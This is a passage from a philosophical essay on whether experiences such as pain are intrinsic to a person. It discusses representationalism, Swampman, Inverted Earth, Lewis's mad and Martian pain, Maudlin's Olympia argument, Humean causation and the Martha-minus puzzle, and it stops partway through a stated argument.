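Harman's observation doesn't prove representationalism, because introspection might miss something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument needs two more premises: that we could introspect any other relevant mental properties our experiences had, and that even the most determined introspection never finds any. Block denies the second, because he thinks he can introspect what he calls mental paint, the features of an experience that enable it to represent what it does, as paint enables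 a canvas to represent a tree. Loar agrees that vision is normally transparent, but in *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia* he complains that some philosophers now think they can get rid of qualia with virtually no work, just by looking hard and failing to find them.

Blurred vision is a good test of this view. If you take off your glasses, a tree looks blurred, but it doesn't look as though the tree itself has fuzzy edges. So the blur seems to be a feature of your experience. Tye replies that when you look at a blurry painting, your experience represents fuzzy edges and exactly where they are. When you look at a tree without your glasses, your experience represents less, because it doesn't specify where the edges are. This account of blur is plausible, but it is harder to see how to extend it to the awfulness of pain, which Lycan himself thinks we can introspect.

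Even if experience is completely transparent, phenomenal externalism doesn't follow. Horgan and David Chalmers are representationalists too, but they think the experiences of internal duplicates represent the same things. The argument for externalism also needs a theory of how a state in the head comes to represent one thing rather than another.

### How a brain state gets its function

Dretske's theory begins with instruments. McIntyre (1999) writes in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?* that, for Dretske, a system represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating, or carrying information about, that property. A thermometer that reads below freezing for weeks may indicate that shops will sell more sweaters, but nobody designed it to do that, so it represents only the temperature.

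Functions explain how a representation can be wrong. If a speedometer's needle points to 50 while the car is doing 60 kilometres per hour, it still represents a speed of 50, because its makers designed that position to indicate 50. It would represent that speed even if the speedometer weren't connected to a car. Similarly, an experience can represent a red tomato when there isn't one.

Nobody designed the woman's nervous system, but Dretske thinks its states can get functions from natural selection or learning. Suppose a state in an animal's brain carried information about damage to its teeth, the animal could use this information, and its descendants inherited the mechanism because it was useful. The state would then have acquired the function of indicating damage to the teeth. An accidental duplicate of the mechanism wouldn't have this function, because it would have no history of selection.

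Tye originally explained representation without natural selection. On his account, a state represents whatever it tracks under optimal conditions, which means roughly that the state would occur when, and because, that thing was present. The two theories have the same general structure:

1. The phenomenal character of an experience depends on which properties it represents in the sensory way.
2. What it represents depends on its function or on what it tracks.
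3. Its function depends on its history, and what it tracks depends on its environment.
4. Two internal duplicates can have different histories or live in different environments.
5. Therefore, two internal duplicates can have experiences with different phenomenal characters.

The argument is valid if the differences in premise 4 can be of the relevant kind. To resist the conclusion, phenomenal internalists have to reject one of the first three premises. Block rejects the first, and Horgan and Chalmers reject the second, at least for the kind of content that matters to experience.

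The externalist has a good reason for the second premise. Unlike internalists, externalists can explain why a pattern of firing produces an experience of something round rather than square. They can say that the pattern has the function of tracking round things and leads to behaviour that suits them, such as cupping your hand to pick one up. Pautz, an internalist, thinks this is the best argument for externalism. Externalism also explains why two people with exactly matching bodies, surroundings and histories would have the same experiences. They would stand in the same tracking relations, and externalists hold that representing a property in experience is simply standing in such a relation.

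Dretske uses an imagined parasite to explain what experiences are like. The parasite attaches itself to a host only if the host's surface is at almost exactly 18°C. He says that if you know what it is to be at 18°C, you know how the host feels to the parasite, because being at 18°C is the property the parasite senses the host as having. On this view, you can find out about the quality of the parasite's experience by examining the host.

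McIntyre objects that Dretske confuses two things we might mean by the way something seems. If someone asks how Degas depicted women, we might answer "as dancers", which describes the women, or "impressionistically", which describes the depicting. Likewise, we can ask which temperature the parasite senses or what it is like for the parasite to sense it. Knowing what 18°C is answers only the first question, and Dretske admits that it won't tell us what it is like to feel that temperature.

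McIntyre also borrows an example from Berkeley. The same bowl of water can feel cool to a hand that has been on a radiator and warm to one that has been in snow, though the water has only one temperature. If both experiences represent that temperature, they differ in what they are like but not in what they represent. But perhaps they correctly represent different things, since heat flows from the first hand into the water and from the water into the second hand. Representationalists often reply to counterexamples in this way, by finding a further property that the experience represents. The reply is persuasive here, although it makes the theory hard to refute.

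McIntyre's distinction is harder to answer. Even if any two experiences that differ also differ in what they represent, we can still ask why representing a damaged tooth hurts. Dretske's theory may explain what the woman's pain is about but not why she minds it.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the molecules there form a perfect duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends. But he has never met them, and he has no ancestors. Nothing in his brain has acquired a function by natural selection or by learning. So on Dretske's account his brain states don't represent anything, and he has no experiences.

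The woman's duplicate, who came into being a minute ago, is in the same position. Her nerve is inflamed, she holds her jaw and she groans. If Dretske is right, she isn't in pain. She doesn't even have unnoticed protopain, at least not in the way an anaesthetised patient does, because her nerve wouldn't hurt even if she were fully awake.

Many philosophers find this incredible. Teleosemantic theories explain mental representation by appeal to biological functions, and *Teleosemantics and Swampman* mentions an informal survey of philosophers sympathetic to explaining the mind in natural terms, which found that the Swampman problem was their main reason for not accepting such theories. But most of the controversy has been about Swampman's thoughts, and someone could hold that he has no thoughts about Davidson's friends and yet feels the mud between his toes. Dretske can't say this, because he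 explains feelings by representation too.

Tye's earlier theory can avoid this problem. If optimal conditions need not be the ones in which a creature's ancestors evolved, a creature without ancestors can have them too. Tye suggested that conditions are optimal for Swampman when his behaviour suits his needs. If he reaches for food when he is hungry and succeeds in picking it up, his visual states track the things around him in the way the theory requires, and he can see the food. Similarly, the woman's duplicate could feel a toothache, since the state in her brain tracks damage to her tooth and makes her do something about it.

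On this version, a toothache tracks a condition of the sufferer's own body, which any duplicate of her shares. Pautz notes Lycan's suggestion that externalists might for this reason accept that some bodily experiences, such as headaches, are intrinsic to the person. Such experiences would still not be intrinsic to the brain, because a brain in a vat has no tooth to track. So a philosopher could be an externalist about seeing a tomato and still think that the woman's duplicate must share her pain, though her brain in a vat need not.

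However, Tye had to say what counts as suiting a creature's needs, and it isn't clear that he could do so without appealing to what creatures of its kind are normally like. According to Pautz, Tye later adopted a historical theory similar to Dretske's, so he would have to say that Swampman feels nothing. In *Consciousness Revisited*, Tye also seems to have given up the claim that phenomenal character is a representational property. In *Is Phenomenal Character Out There in the World?*, Speaks (2015) found this surprising because no one had done more than Tye to defend that claim.

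Pautz thinks materialists can't put much weight on what we can imagine, including Swampman having experiences, which is impossible on Dretske's theory. We can just as easily imagine a zombie, or a creature with a brain exactly like ours that sees green where we see red. If imagining these things showed that they were possible, it would refute the view that experiences are brain states as well as Dretske's view. A materialist who thinks imagination misleads us about the brain therefore has little reason to trust it about whether experience depends on history.

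### The last ten seconds

Pautz thinks the real oddity of Dretske's theory is what it implies about time. Suppose the woman's toothache lasts ten seconds. It seems that whether she has it can depend only on what things are like during those ten seconds. Pautz calls this claim phenomenal localism. It is weaker than phenomenal internalism, because it allows her experience to depend on anything in the universe that exists at the time.

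Older theories on which experience is a relation to something outside the subject are compatible with localism. On naive realism, for example, when you see a tomato, the red you are aware of is the colour of its surface, and you have the experience because you are in direct contact with that colour. If the tomato is in front of you now, it doesn't matter what happened last year. On Dretske's theory, by contrast, if the whole universe had come into existence at the start of the ten seconds, with everything just as it actually was, there would have been no toothache. And if our ancestors had evolved differently, a state that now makes you see red might have made you see green, just as a red traffic light might have meant "go" under a different convention.

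This is a better objection than the one from phenomenal internalism, since it doesn't also require us to dismiss naive realism. But Pautz thinks Dretske could resist it. Philosophers have given serious reasons to doubt similar claims that we might once have accepted, such as the claim that what you mean by "water" depends only on you, or that whether one event causes another depends only on what is happening at the time. A small child can also tell at a glance that something is a heart without knowing anything about evolution, even if being a heart depends on an evolutionary history. Perhaps we can likewise tell that we are in pain without knowing everything that makes it so, and wrongly conclude that nothing in the past helps make it pain.

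This shows how localism could be false even though it seems true. But being a heart differs from being in pain, because we can learn that something isn't a heart without learning anything about what it does. Suppose a surgeon finds a duplicate of a heart that formed by chance. She might agree that it isn't really a heart and transplant it anyway, because it pumps blood just as well. If Dretske is right about the woman's duplicate, however, we would learn that someone who seemed to be in agony was not. It seems much stranger for a fact about last year to settle whether someone is in agony than whether something is a heart.

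### Inverted Earth

Swampman has no history, but we can also compare two people with different histories. In *Inverted Earth*, Block (1990) describes a planet where everything has the opposite colour to its counterpart on Earth. The sky is yellow and ripe tomatoes are green. The inhabitants also use colour words in the opposite way, so they call their yellow sky "blue".

One night, scientists kidnap you, put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes and take you to Inverted Earth. The lenses cancel out the difference between the planets. When you wake up, the sky looks blue to you, and everyone around you calls it "blue". At first you are mistaken, because the sky is yellow. But after many years among these people, Block thinks, you will mean by "blue" what they mean, and your visual states will represent the colours that normally cause them there. Looking at the sky will then give you an experience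 that represents yellow, though it will presumably feel just as it always did.

If someone could have an experience that feels like our experiences of blue things but represents yellow, representationalism would be false. *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism* explains that, according to the theory, two experiences that represent the same colour have to feel the same.

Representationalists could deny that what you see would ever change. Even if your words took on new meanings, you would still have the visual system you inherited from your ancestors on Earth. Dretske's theory of evolved functions fits this reply well, since moving doesn't change the history of your species. But it implies that you would misperceive the sky for the rest of your life, even though you got around perfectly well and agreed with everyone you met. Other representationalists give up phenomenal externalism.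 They say that your experience has one kind of content that depends on your surroundings and changes with them, and another that stays the same and determines what the experience is like.

Lycan and, at one time, Tye preferred to say that your experience would change along with what it represents, so that after enough years the sky would look yellow to you. Block objects that you would notice the change. You would remember the colour of the sky on your last birthday and on earlier ones, and it would never have seemed to change. Memory can be wrong, but Block sees no reason to think that it must be wrong here.

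They reply that your memories change too. When you say, after many years, that the sky looks as "blue" as it did when you were a child, you mean yellow by "blue", and you seem to remember a yellow sky. This memory is false, because the sky looked blue to you as a child. So your experience may have changed even though you notice no change.

This answers the argument from memory, but only by making the supposed change undetectable to you. The change is also hard to imagine. If the sky's appearance went gradually from blue to yellow, you might expect it to pass through green, which nobody thinks would happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a belief about blue wouldn't pass through being about green on its way to being about yellow, either. But we can understand how a word could refer partly to each colour while its meaning is changing, and it is harder to understand how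 an experience could be partly of each in this way.

Philosophers still disagree about which reply is best. Bartlett (2008), in *On the Correct Treatment of Inverted Earth*, argues that the example causes even more trouble for theories like Tye's than their critics suppose. Bain (2007), in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, discusses problems for externalists who say that inverting lenses would eventually change the colours we experience and for those who say they wouldn't. He thinks both sets of problems can be solved.

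In a second version of the example, which involves no kidnapping, a species just like ours evolved on Inverted Earth, under a light that made yellow things reflect into their eyes what blue things reflect into ours. When one of them looks at the yellow sky, his brain is in the same state as yours when you look at a blue one. But in his species this state has the function of indicating yellow, so on Dretske's theory his sky looks yellow to him and ours looks blue to you. Nobody's experience changes, so the theory doesn't conflict with anyone's memory. The only objection is that duplicates couldn't differ in this way, which is the claim in dispute.

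An Inverted Earth is harder to construct for pain. It would need a species in which the state that indicates tooth damage in us has the function of indicating healthy teeth. Its members would be internally just like us, so whenever they were in this state they would stop chewing, hold their jaws and groan. Natural selection would hardly favour animals that did this only when their teeth were fine. The behaviour that pain causes limits what it could have evolved to indicate, whereas colour experiences can vary freely in what they represent because it doesn't matter much what colour the sky is. So externalists may have to admit fewer cases in which one duplicate is in pain and the other feels something else. They still have to deal with Swampman, who has no evolved functions.

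### Telling two experiences apart

If what you feel depends on your surroundings or your ancestors, it may seem that you couldn't know what you feel without investigating them. Philosophers had already discussed a similar problem about thoughts. Suppose there is a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. When you think about water, your duplicate there thinks about this other liquid. You can't tell by introspection which liquid you are thinking about, which raises the question of how you can know what you are thinking.

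The usual answer is that a thought about your own thought gets its content from the thought it is about. If your desire is for water, your belief that you want water is also about water. Your duplicate has a different desire and a matching belief about it, so you are both right. Levine, in *Knowing What It's Like*, agrees that externalists can give the same answer for experience. When you see a sunset and think it looks reddish-orange, you use the same means of representing the colour as your visual system does, and you don't need to know any physics.

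But Levine thinks they face another problem. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and didn't want to marry his mother. He didn't know that Jocasta was his mother, and he couldn't have found out by reflection. But he could know by reflection that he had two different thoughts. If he later learned that both were about the same woman, he wouldn't have to conclude that he had been having only one thought, because thoughts can differ in how they represent something as well as in what they represent.

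Suppose you are having two colour experiences at once that seem different, one reddish and one greenish. Levine says nothing you could learn about the outside world should persuade you that they are alike. But if phenomenal character is just a matter of which external property an experience represents, you could discover that both represent the same property. You would then have to say that they had never differed in what they were like, which Levine considers absurd.

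Levine imagines a creature with an eye on each side of its head, which moves back and forth along a track and can't turn around. Each eye sees only half of the creature's world, and one eye is colour-inverted relative to the other. When there are red things on both sides, the creature thinks it is seeing two colours. If visitors from Earth explain that there is only one, it may believe them, but it will still think that the two sides look different.

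An externalist can reply that the two eyes represent different properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, if the eyes function differently enough, they may belong to two visual systems. A thing might then have one colour for the left system and another for the right, just as it might for two different species. This seems a reasonable account of the creature, but it again makes what an experience represents depend partly on how the subject responds to it.

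Pautz replies in a note that everyone faces a version of this problem. If experiences are brain states, a neuroscientist could in principle tell you that two experiences you believed to be different were the same brain state, and you would have to give up your belief or reject the theory. Levine can answer that this would be a mistake about something inside you. He allows that a fault in your mind could make you misjudge your own experiences, and objects only to corrections from outside. But the woman can introspect neither her neurons nor her ancestors. If she can be wrong about an experience because of facts about her neurons, we need a reason why she couldn't be wrong because of facts about her ancestors. Saying that experience is internal would assume what Levine was trying to show.

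Dretske's theory raises another worry about knowledge. The woman knows that she has a toothache, so if she also knows that the theory is true, she can infer that the universe didn't begin ten seconds ago. It would be surprising if she could refute this old sceptical hypothesis by having a toothache. Externalists can reply that she is also relying on Dretske's theory, and that it is hard to see how she could be confident of the theory unless she already believed in evolution.

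### Electric shocks

Pautz (2014), in *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism*, thinks these thought experiments have distracted both sides from the real issue. He says the best argument against phenomenal externalism is that it conflicts with decades of research in psychophysics and neuroscience. His argument is about how experiences resemble each other, unlike the argument from correlations, which he rejects.

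Blue looks more like purple than like green, but blue things reflect light more like green things than like purple things. If seeing a colour were just representing how something reflects light, we might expect the resemblances between our experiences to match the resemblances between surfaces. Instead they seem to match resemblances between brain states. The mismatch is even greater for smells, which often correspond poorly to the chemistry of what we sniff.

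We can make a similar argument about how much a pain hurts. The psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers to the strength of what they felt, and found that for many kinds of stimulus the results fit a simple formula, now known as Stevens's power law:

ψ = kφⁿ

Here ψ is the felt intensity, φ is the physical intensity of the stimulus, and k is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent n depends on the kind of stimulus. If n is 1, doubling the stimulus doubles the sensation. For the brightness of a light in the dark, Stevens's exponent was about a third, so doubling the light makes it look only about 26% brighter. For an electric current passed through the fingers, he gave an exponent of about 3.5, so doubling the current makes the shock feel roughly eleven times as strong, and a 20% increase makes it feel almost twice as strong.

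A tracking theorist seems to have trouble explaining why the intensity of the sensation rises so much faster than the strength of the current, if that intensity is just the current's strength as the experience represents it. An internalist can simply answer that what we feel depends on how strongly the brain responds. Researchers using brain scans have found several areas where activity increases with the amount of pain people report. If the response of these areas grows as steeply as the pain does, the stimulus affects the amount of pain only through its effect on the brain.

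We shouldn't rely heavily on the number 3.5. Experimenters have obtained different exponents with different methods, and Stevens measured what people said about their sensations. Someone who calls one shock "ten" and another "twenty" may not feel the second as exactly twice as intense. Brain scans don't measure felt intensity either, since most detect changes in blood flow, which are only indirectly related to how fast neurons fire. But these problems probably don't account for the whole mismatch between stimulus and sensation, since it also appears in other senses.

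Externalists can say that we misperceive how much stronger one stimulus is than another. An experience may correctly represent two shocks as different but exaggerate the difference. But the exaggeration is systematic. If a state tracks the strength of a current in every normal person, and always goes up elevenfold when the current doubles, it is unclear what makes it represent the current as eleven times as strong rather than twice as strong.

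A better reply is that pain represents something other than the current. The body needs to avoid burns rather than measure current, and doubling a current produces four times as much heat if the resistance stays the same. The physical quantity that matters to the body may therefore itself rise steeply. Brian Cutter and Tye develop a reply of this kind, in which a pain represents a bodily disturbance as bad for the creature to some degree. How bad it is depends on the creature's needs as well as on the tissue. If the same injury is more dangerous to one species than to another, members of the first species might feel more pain and still represent their situation correctly.

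This reply explains why pain should be out of proportion to any simple measure of the stimulus. But to show that it is true, someone would have to measure the harm without relying on how much it hurts, then show that pain tracks the harm more closely than it tracks brain activity. Many pains don't seem to pass this test. A kidney stone, for example, is often less dangerous than a painless tumour. Externalists can say that the stone's pain exaggerates the harm, but the more exaggerations they allow, the less their theory predicts. Pautz (2013) presents the evidence in detail in *The real trouble for phenomenal externalists*, and Colin Klein and David Hilbert respond to it in the same volume.

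The evidence is mainly a problem for the claim that what an experience represents fully determines what it is like. Everyone who has taken part in these experiments has had a normal evolutionary history, so the results don't show how Swampman would react to a shock, except that he would give it the same rating. A historical theorist could therefore concede that the brain's response determines how intense a pain is and still hold that a brain state is a pain only if it has the right history. On that theory, the woman's pain would get worse as her nerve became more inflamed, while her duplicate, whose nerve was in the same condition, would still feel nothing. But the theory would then need to explain why history affects whether something hurts but not how much.

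## Whether pain depends on what would have happened or on what is normal for a kind

A theory can ignore evolutionary history and still make the woman's toothache depend on more than her. For a functionalist, her state is a pain because of what tends to cause it and what it tends to make her do. But a state may have these tendencies in most people and not in her, and it may have them even if nothing ever triggers them. So a functionalist has to decide whether her pain depends on other people, or on things that would have happened but didn't.

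### The madman and the Martian

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), David Lewis imagined a man whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it. It makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who has no neurons and whose mind works by hydraulics. If you pinch the Martian's skin, many small cavities in his feet fill with fluid, and he groans and tries to make you stop.

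Lewis thought the madman and the Martian could both be in pain, but simple theories allow only one or the other, as Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*. If being in pain is just being in a state that plays the usual role, the madman isn't in pain, because none of his states plays that role. If pain is a kind of nerve activity, such as the firing of C-fibres, the Martian isn't in pain, because he has no nerves.

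Lewis combined the two theories. In *Reduction of Mind*, he says that a word for a mental state means the state that "typically occupies" a certain causal role. A state can typically occupy a role without always occupying it. So if C-fibre firing typically plays the role of pain in human beings, it is pain in all of them, including the madman. In Martians, pain is the inflated cavities, because they play that role.

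This requires a way to choose the population. Lewis thought it should preferably be ours, since "pain" is our word, but also one that the creature belongs to and isn't exceptional in, and a natural kind such as a species. These preferences can conflict. In a small group of people, the state that is pain for the rest of us might play the role of thirst. When one of them is in this state, we could regard him as a madman in pain or as a normal member of his group who is thirsty. Lewis thought there might be no right answer.

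The theory implies that internal duplicates can differ in whether they are in pain. Suppose the madman has an exact duplicate from another species, whose members are all like the madman. Both finish their exercise, snap their fingers and start thinking about mathematics. According to Lewis, the madman is in pain but his duplicate is not, because the duplicate's state typically helps members of his species to do mathematics.

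The woman's duplicate, who came into being a minute ago, is less of a problem for Lewis than for Dretske. Whether we count her as human or as the only member of her kind, her state plays the role of pain, and Lewis didn't require that state to have a history. But on his theory, a unique creature could not be in pain if it was neither like us nor in a state that played the role of pain. Lewis accepted this and said his intuitions about such a case were too weak to matter.

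Eric Schwitzgebel discusses a more disturbing consequence of Lewis's theory in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011). If the madman is in pain only because of what is typical in his population, we might be able to relieve his pain by killing everyone else. Suppose a plague spares only people like him. Finger-snapping is now the typical effect of his state among living humans, so his pain should have stopped, although nothing inside him has changed. Lewis could count the dead as part of the population. But if he also counted people who aren't yet born, the madman's pain today could depend on whether his condition becomes common in a thousand years.

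Lewis said that pain is a feeling, so for a state to be pain and for it to feel painful are the same thing. This was his reply to the objection that he has told us only when to call a state "pain" and not how it feels. In his 1983 *Postscript*, he added that part of pain's role is to make people judge that they are in pain and recognise the feeling when it returns.

This is a fair answer to the charge that he left feeling out, but it makes the two duplicates harder to accept. They differ in whether they hurt, and not only in how we should label them, even though they would make all the same judgments about themselves in the same words. It is also doubtful that the madman supports the theory. We readily believe that he is in pain because we imagine him having the feeling we have, with unusual effects. That thought seems to be about him, not about what C-fibres do in his neighbours. A theory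 on which pain is a type of brain state explains the madman's pain just as well, though it doesn't account for the Martian's.

### Olympia

Functionalists can avoid making pain depend on a population by considering only what a state would do in the creature that has it. Computationalists, for example, think a system is conscious because of the program it is running, which specifies exactly how it would respond to every possible input. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that they must accept that a toothache depends on machinery that does nothing.

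Maudlin relies on the principle that what a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period. An object that doesn't interact with the system at all shouldn't make any difference. His argument doesn't assume that machines are made of the wrong material. He finds it incomprehensible that pulses of water in pipes could produce a toothache, but he finds it just as incomprehensible that impulses in neurons could.

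Suppose that running a certain program on a certain input produces a toothache, and that a clockwork machine called Klara can run it. Klara stores her data in a row of water troughs, each of which is either full or empty. At each step, she checks a trough, fills it, empties it or leaves it alone, and then goes to another trough. What she finds determines what she does next. Maudlin turns her into a new machine, Olympia, in four steps:

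1. He puts the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them on this run. If she returns to a trough, he adds a second one at the later point in the row and joins the two with a pipe, so that they share their contents.
2. He replaces Klara with an arm that moves along the row from left to right. Where she would empty a trough, the arm hits a rod that opens the drain. Where she would fill one, a hose on the arm fills it.
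3. He attaches a float to each trough, at the water level Klara would find there on this run. A latch holds the float still until the arm passes.
4. He connects each float by a chain to a copy of Klara, which a block of wood has frozen at the corresponding step. If the water is ever at a different level, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over while another chain stops the arm.

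After the second step, the arm makes all the right changes in the right order, but it would do the same whatever was in the troughs. A computationalist will say that it isn't running Klara's program and has no toothache. After the fourth step, Olympia would respond correctly to any input, so she is running the program and should have the toothache. But on the original input, no float moves, the chains hang slack and every copy of Klara stays frozen, so the arm does the same thing whether or not the copies are there.

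We can even leave the copies in place. Maudlin imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the gears of each one. If the wooden block ever came out, the gears would jam on the metal, so Olympia would no longer respond correctly to other inputs. The computationalist has to say that the metal has stopped her toothache, although it never touches the gears. Or the chains might rust over many runs, until one day they would snap if anything pulled them. The computationalist has to say that her toothache would disappear that day, even though nothing pulls the chains.

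Maudlin argues that the metal changes what would have happened without changing Olympia's physical activity. He compares it to removing pins that the ball never goes near from a pinball table. Removing them can change the path the ball would have taken if you had launched it differently, but the ball rolls exactly as it did before. He also applies the argument to brains. If two perfect recordings showed the same neurons firing in the same pattern, we would infer that the person had the same experience both times. A computationalist would have to ask whether someone had cut an unused connection between the two recordings.

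The frozen copies are parts of Olympia, so her toothache could still be intrinsic to her, though not to the parts of her that are moving. But the idle machinery could also be outside the person in pain. Suppose a device in the next room monitors the woman's brain and would shut it down if any neuron did something other than what it actually does. No neuron does, so the device never acts, but its presence changes nearly everything that would have happened in her brain under other circumstances. If her toothache depends on what would have happened, it depends on the device and isn't intrinsic to her.

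### Replies to Maudlin

In *Conscious Computations*, Valerie Hardcastle thinks Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the computation that actually takes place. If only the actual computation matters, the metal makes no difference, because it affects only what Olympia would have done with other inputs. But then we need some other reason to deny that the arm performs this computation by itself.

Colin Klein replied in 2008 by appealing to dispositions. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if you dropped it. Similarly, the woman's neurons keep their dispositions when the device is switched on. On Klein's account, a system runs a program when its parts exercise the right dispositions, and it doesn't need extra parts to deal with inputs it never receives, so the unused machinery and the device are both irrelevant.

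This is a good answer to the case of the device, but the arm again seems to be a problem. In *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, Klein argues that machines that merely reproduce a fixed series of changes belong with what Alan Turing called O-machines, even if they would behave like ordinary computers in other circumstances. An O-machine can get an answer from an "oracle" without working it out by ordinary steps. So Olympia computes, but someone who thinks an ordinary computer could be conscious needn't think Olympia could be.

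Gary Bartlett argues that Klein's dispositional account doesn't save computationalism. He thinks a computer must be sensitive to its input, since otherwise a rock or a pail of water could count as performing almost any computation. Some philosophers argue that any sufficiently complex object runs every program of a certain kind. As *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* points out, Maudlin's argument doesn't need this claim. Maudlin assumes that requirements about what would have happened are enough to exclude the rock, which makes it hard for computationalists to answer him by dropping those requirements.

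Chalmers argues in *The Conscious Mind* that a system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. This suggests that Olympia resembles Klara less than Maudlin supposes. Klara may be in a certain state because thousands of gears are in certain positions and affect each other. Olympia counts as in the same state only because her arm is above a certain trough. If a toothache requires many interacting parts, Olympia may not have one.

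Maudlin could accept this. He concludes that running a program isn't sufficient for consciousness, but he allows that a silicon or hydraulic brain could be conscious if its parts interacted as our neurons do. But Chalmers's account also concerns how the parts would have interacted in other states, so it doesn't explain why jamming an unused part should matter. To avoid that problem, we would have to say that only actual interactions count.

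A stronger view is that what would have happened never matters. Builes and Hare, in *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?*, discuss, without arguing for it, the principle that whether a thing is conscious depends only on its intrinsic, non-modal properties, meaning how it is in itself and not how it would or could behave. The principle is one of three views that together imply that each of us has a huge number of conscious beings nearby. If the principle is true, neither the metal nor the device could affect a toothache. But functionalism would be false, since a functional role depends partly on what a state would do.

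Someone who accepts this principle also has to decide whether causation is modal. Maudlin discusses an example by Arnold Zuboff in which someone cuts all the connections between the neurons in a brain and gives each neuron a cartridge that makes it fire exactly when it would have fired if still connected. If causal relations are modal, the principle implies that losing them can't be what stops the brain from having a toothache. We could avoid this implication if it is a non-modal fact that one neuron makes another fire, but whether it is depends on what causation is.

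### If laws are only patterns

Lewis thought causation ultimately depends on patterns. On his view, known as Humeanism, everything true of our world depends on which qualities exist at each point in space and time. The laws of nature are the truths that describe this arrangement most simply and informatively. On a cruder version of this view, a bonfire causes smoke if smoke always accompanies bonfires. Whether the bonfire in your garden causes smoke would then depend partly on bonfires elsewhere.

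If what a brain state causes also depends on patterns elsewhere, functionalists have a problem even if they never mention populations or programs. John Hawthorne uses this to argue against Humeanism in *Why Humeans are out of their minds* (2004). He claims that any duplicate of a region that wholly contains him would contain someone with his conscious life, and that his conscious life requires certain causal relations. If Humeanism is true, a duplicate region might lack these relations because of what happened outside it. He concludes that Humeanism is false.

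These three claims can't all be true: causation depends on the pattern of the whole world, being in pain is a matter of causal role, and duplicates always share their pains. Hawthorne rejects the claim about causation, while Lewis was prepared to reject the one about duplicates. In 1994 Lewis called it "an unpleasant surprise" that the causal roles of his brain states weren't entirely local, but he accepted it (quoted in Friend 2021, *Why I'm not a Humean*).

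Weatherson, in *Humeans Aren’t Out of Their Minds*, thinks Humeans can avoid this choice. A piece of tin is "either made of tin or married" whatever its surroundings, although that property is extrinsic. Containing an uncle is also extrinsic, but every duplicate of the Earth and its whole history contains uncles because it also contains their nieces and nephews. Weatherson thinks human bodies may have their causal properties in the same way. A body contains billions of billions of particles that interact systematically. Even if most of the universe followed different patterns, the simplest and most informative description of the universe might include a law that our physics holds within that body.

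Pallies (2019), in *Why Humean Causation is Extrinsic*, replies that this won't always be so. If a duplicate of his body floated alone in a void, particles would seem to appear and disappear at its edges, where they enter and leave his real body. Energy wouldn't be conserved, so our physics wouldn't hold there. He also imagines an author with a notebook, surrounded by a ring of planets, one of which is a duplicate of the Earth. Whenever she describes an event, it happens a second later on one of the planets. Pallies argues that this simple pattern would be a law and would override the patterns on each planet. If there had been no bonfire, she would still have written about the smoke, and the smoke would still have appeared, so the bonfire doesn't cause the smoke.

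Similarly, on that planet the inflamed nerve in a woman's tooth wouldn't cause her groans. If pain has to play its usual causal role there, she isn't in pain, even though her brain matches that of the woman in our waiting room. A Humean could reply that adding our physics for this one planet would make the description much more informative. But a single duplicate with a different causal role is enough to show that causal role is extrinsic, and it is hard to believe that no possible surroundings would produce one.

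Weatherson also doubts that duplicates must share their whole conscious lives. In his example, Tweedledee faces a symmetrical landscape and has an overwhelming feeling of symmetry. Tweedledum contains a duplicate of Tweedledee but also has extra cells that sense magnetic fields, and a magnetic disturbance on his left spoils the feeling. So the feeling of symmetry seems to depend on the absence of other feelings. This may be right about symmetry, but a toothache doesn't seem to depend on the absence of a magnetic sense.

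Friend agrees that Hawthorne's first premise is too strong and replaces it with the weaker claim that there is some region containing him, perhaps a very large one, whose duplicates always contain someone with some kind of conscious life. Humeans can't guarantee even this if consciousness requires causation. Our universe might have a duplicate within a much larger world, where different patterns determined what caused what. Whether anyone in such a universe was conscious would then depend on whether the world contained anything else. Friend finds that bewildering, since each of us seems to know directly that we are conscious.

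Friend argues that consciousness requires causal relations by imagining two people with exactly matching brains and considering an object made of the front of one brain and the back of the other. Its parts do just what the parts of a conscious brain do, but presumably it isn't conscious, because the front and back don't interact. Distance alone doesn't seem to explain this, since slightly squashing a brain needn't make anyone unconscious. If a surgeon connected the two parts with very fast cables, we would be less sure that the object wasn't conscious.

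This is a good reason to think that interaction matters, but Humeans could describe the interaction without calling it causation. In a normal brain, a signal travels along one neuron, reaches the next and is followed by another signal. The same events happen in the same order on the author's planet, whatever its laws are. They don't happen in Friend's scattered object or between Zuboff's disconnected neurons. If pain were just such a local sequence of events, it could be intrinsic to the brain even though causation was not. But then we would have to say what the Martian has in common with us when he is in pain. No signals travel along neurons in him, and Lewis counted the Martian's inflated cavities as pain because they play the same causal role as pain does in us.

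## Whether being conscious depends on what a thing is part of

Suppose the woman's toothache is just a local sequence of events in her brain. Those events happen inside her, but also inside her head, inside all of her except one foot, and inside the waiting room. We don't normally think all of these things have a toothache. But some of them differ very little from the woman, so it is hard to say what they lack. Perhaps a thing can fail to be conscious just because it is part of something larger.

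### Mary and Martha-minus

Martha has all her fingers. Mary is exactly like Martha, except that she has lost her right index finger. Martha-minus is all of Martha except her right index finger, so it matches Mary atom for atom. Mary is conscious, but Martha-minus seems not to be, because only one conscious being is sitting in Martha's chair. If Martha-minus were a second conscious being, all of Martha except a thumb would be a third, and there would be thousands more.

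The names come from Sider, but the puzzle comes from Merricks (1998), in *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience*. His version involves one person, who accidentally slices off her finger. Immediately afterwards, certain atoms make up a conscious being. Immediately before, the same atoms in the same arrangement made up only a part of one. (In reality her blood would start to clot, but the example works just as well if she loses a single atom from the finger and nothing else has had time to react.)

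We can set out the argument like this:

1. Being conscious is an intrinsic property.
2. Mary is conscious and Martha-minus is not.
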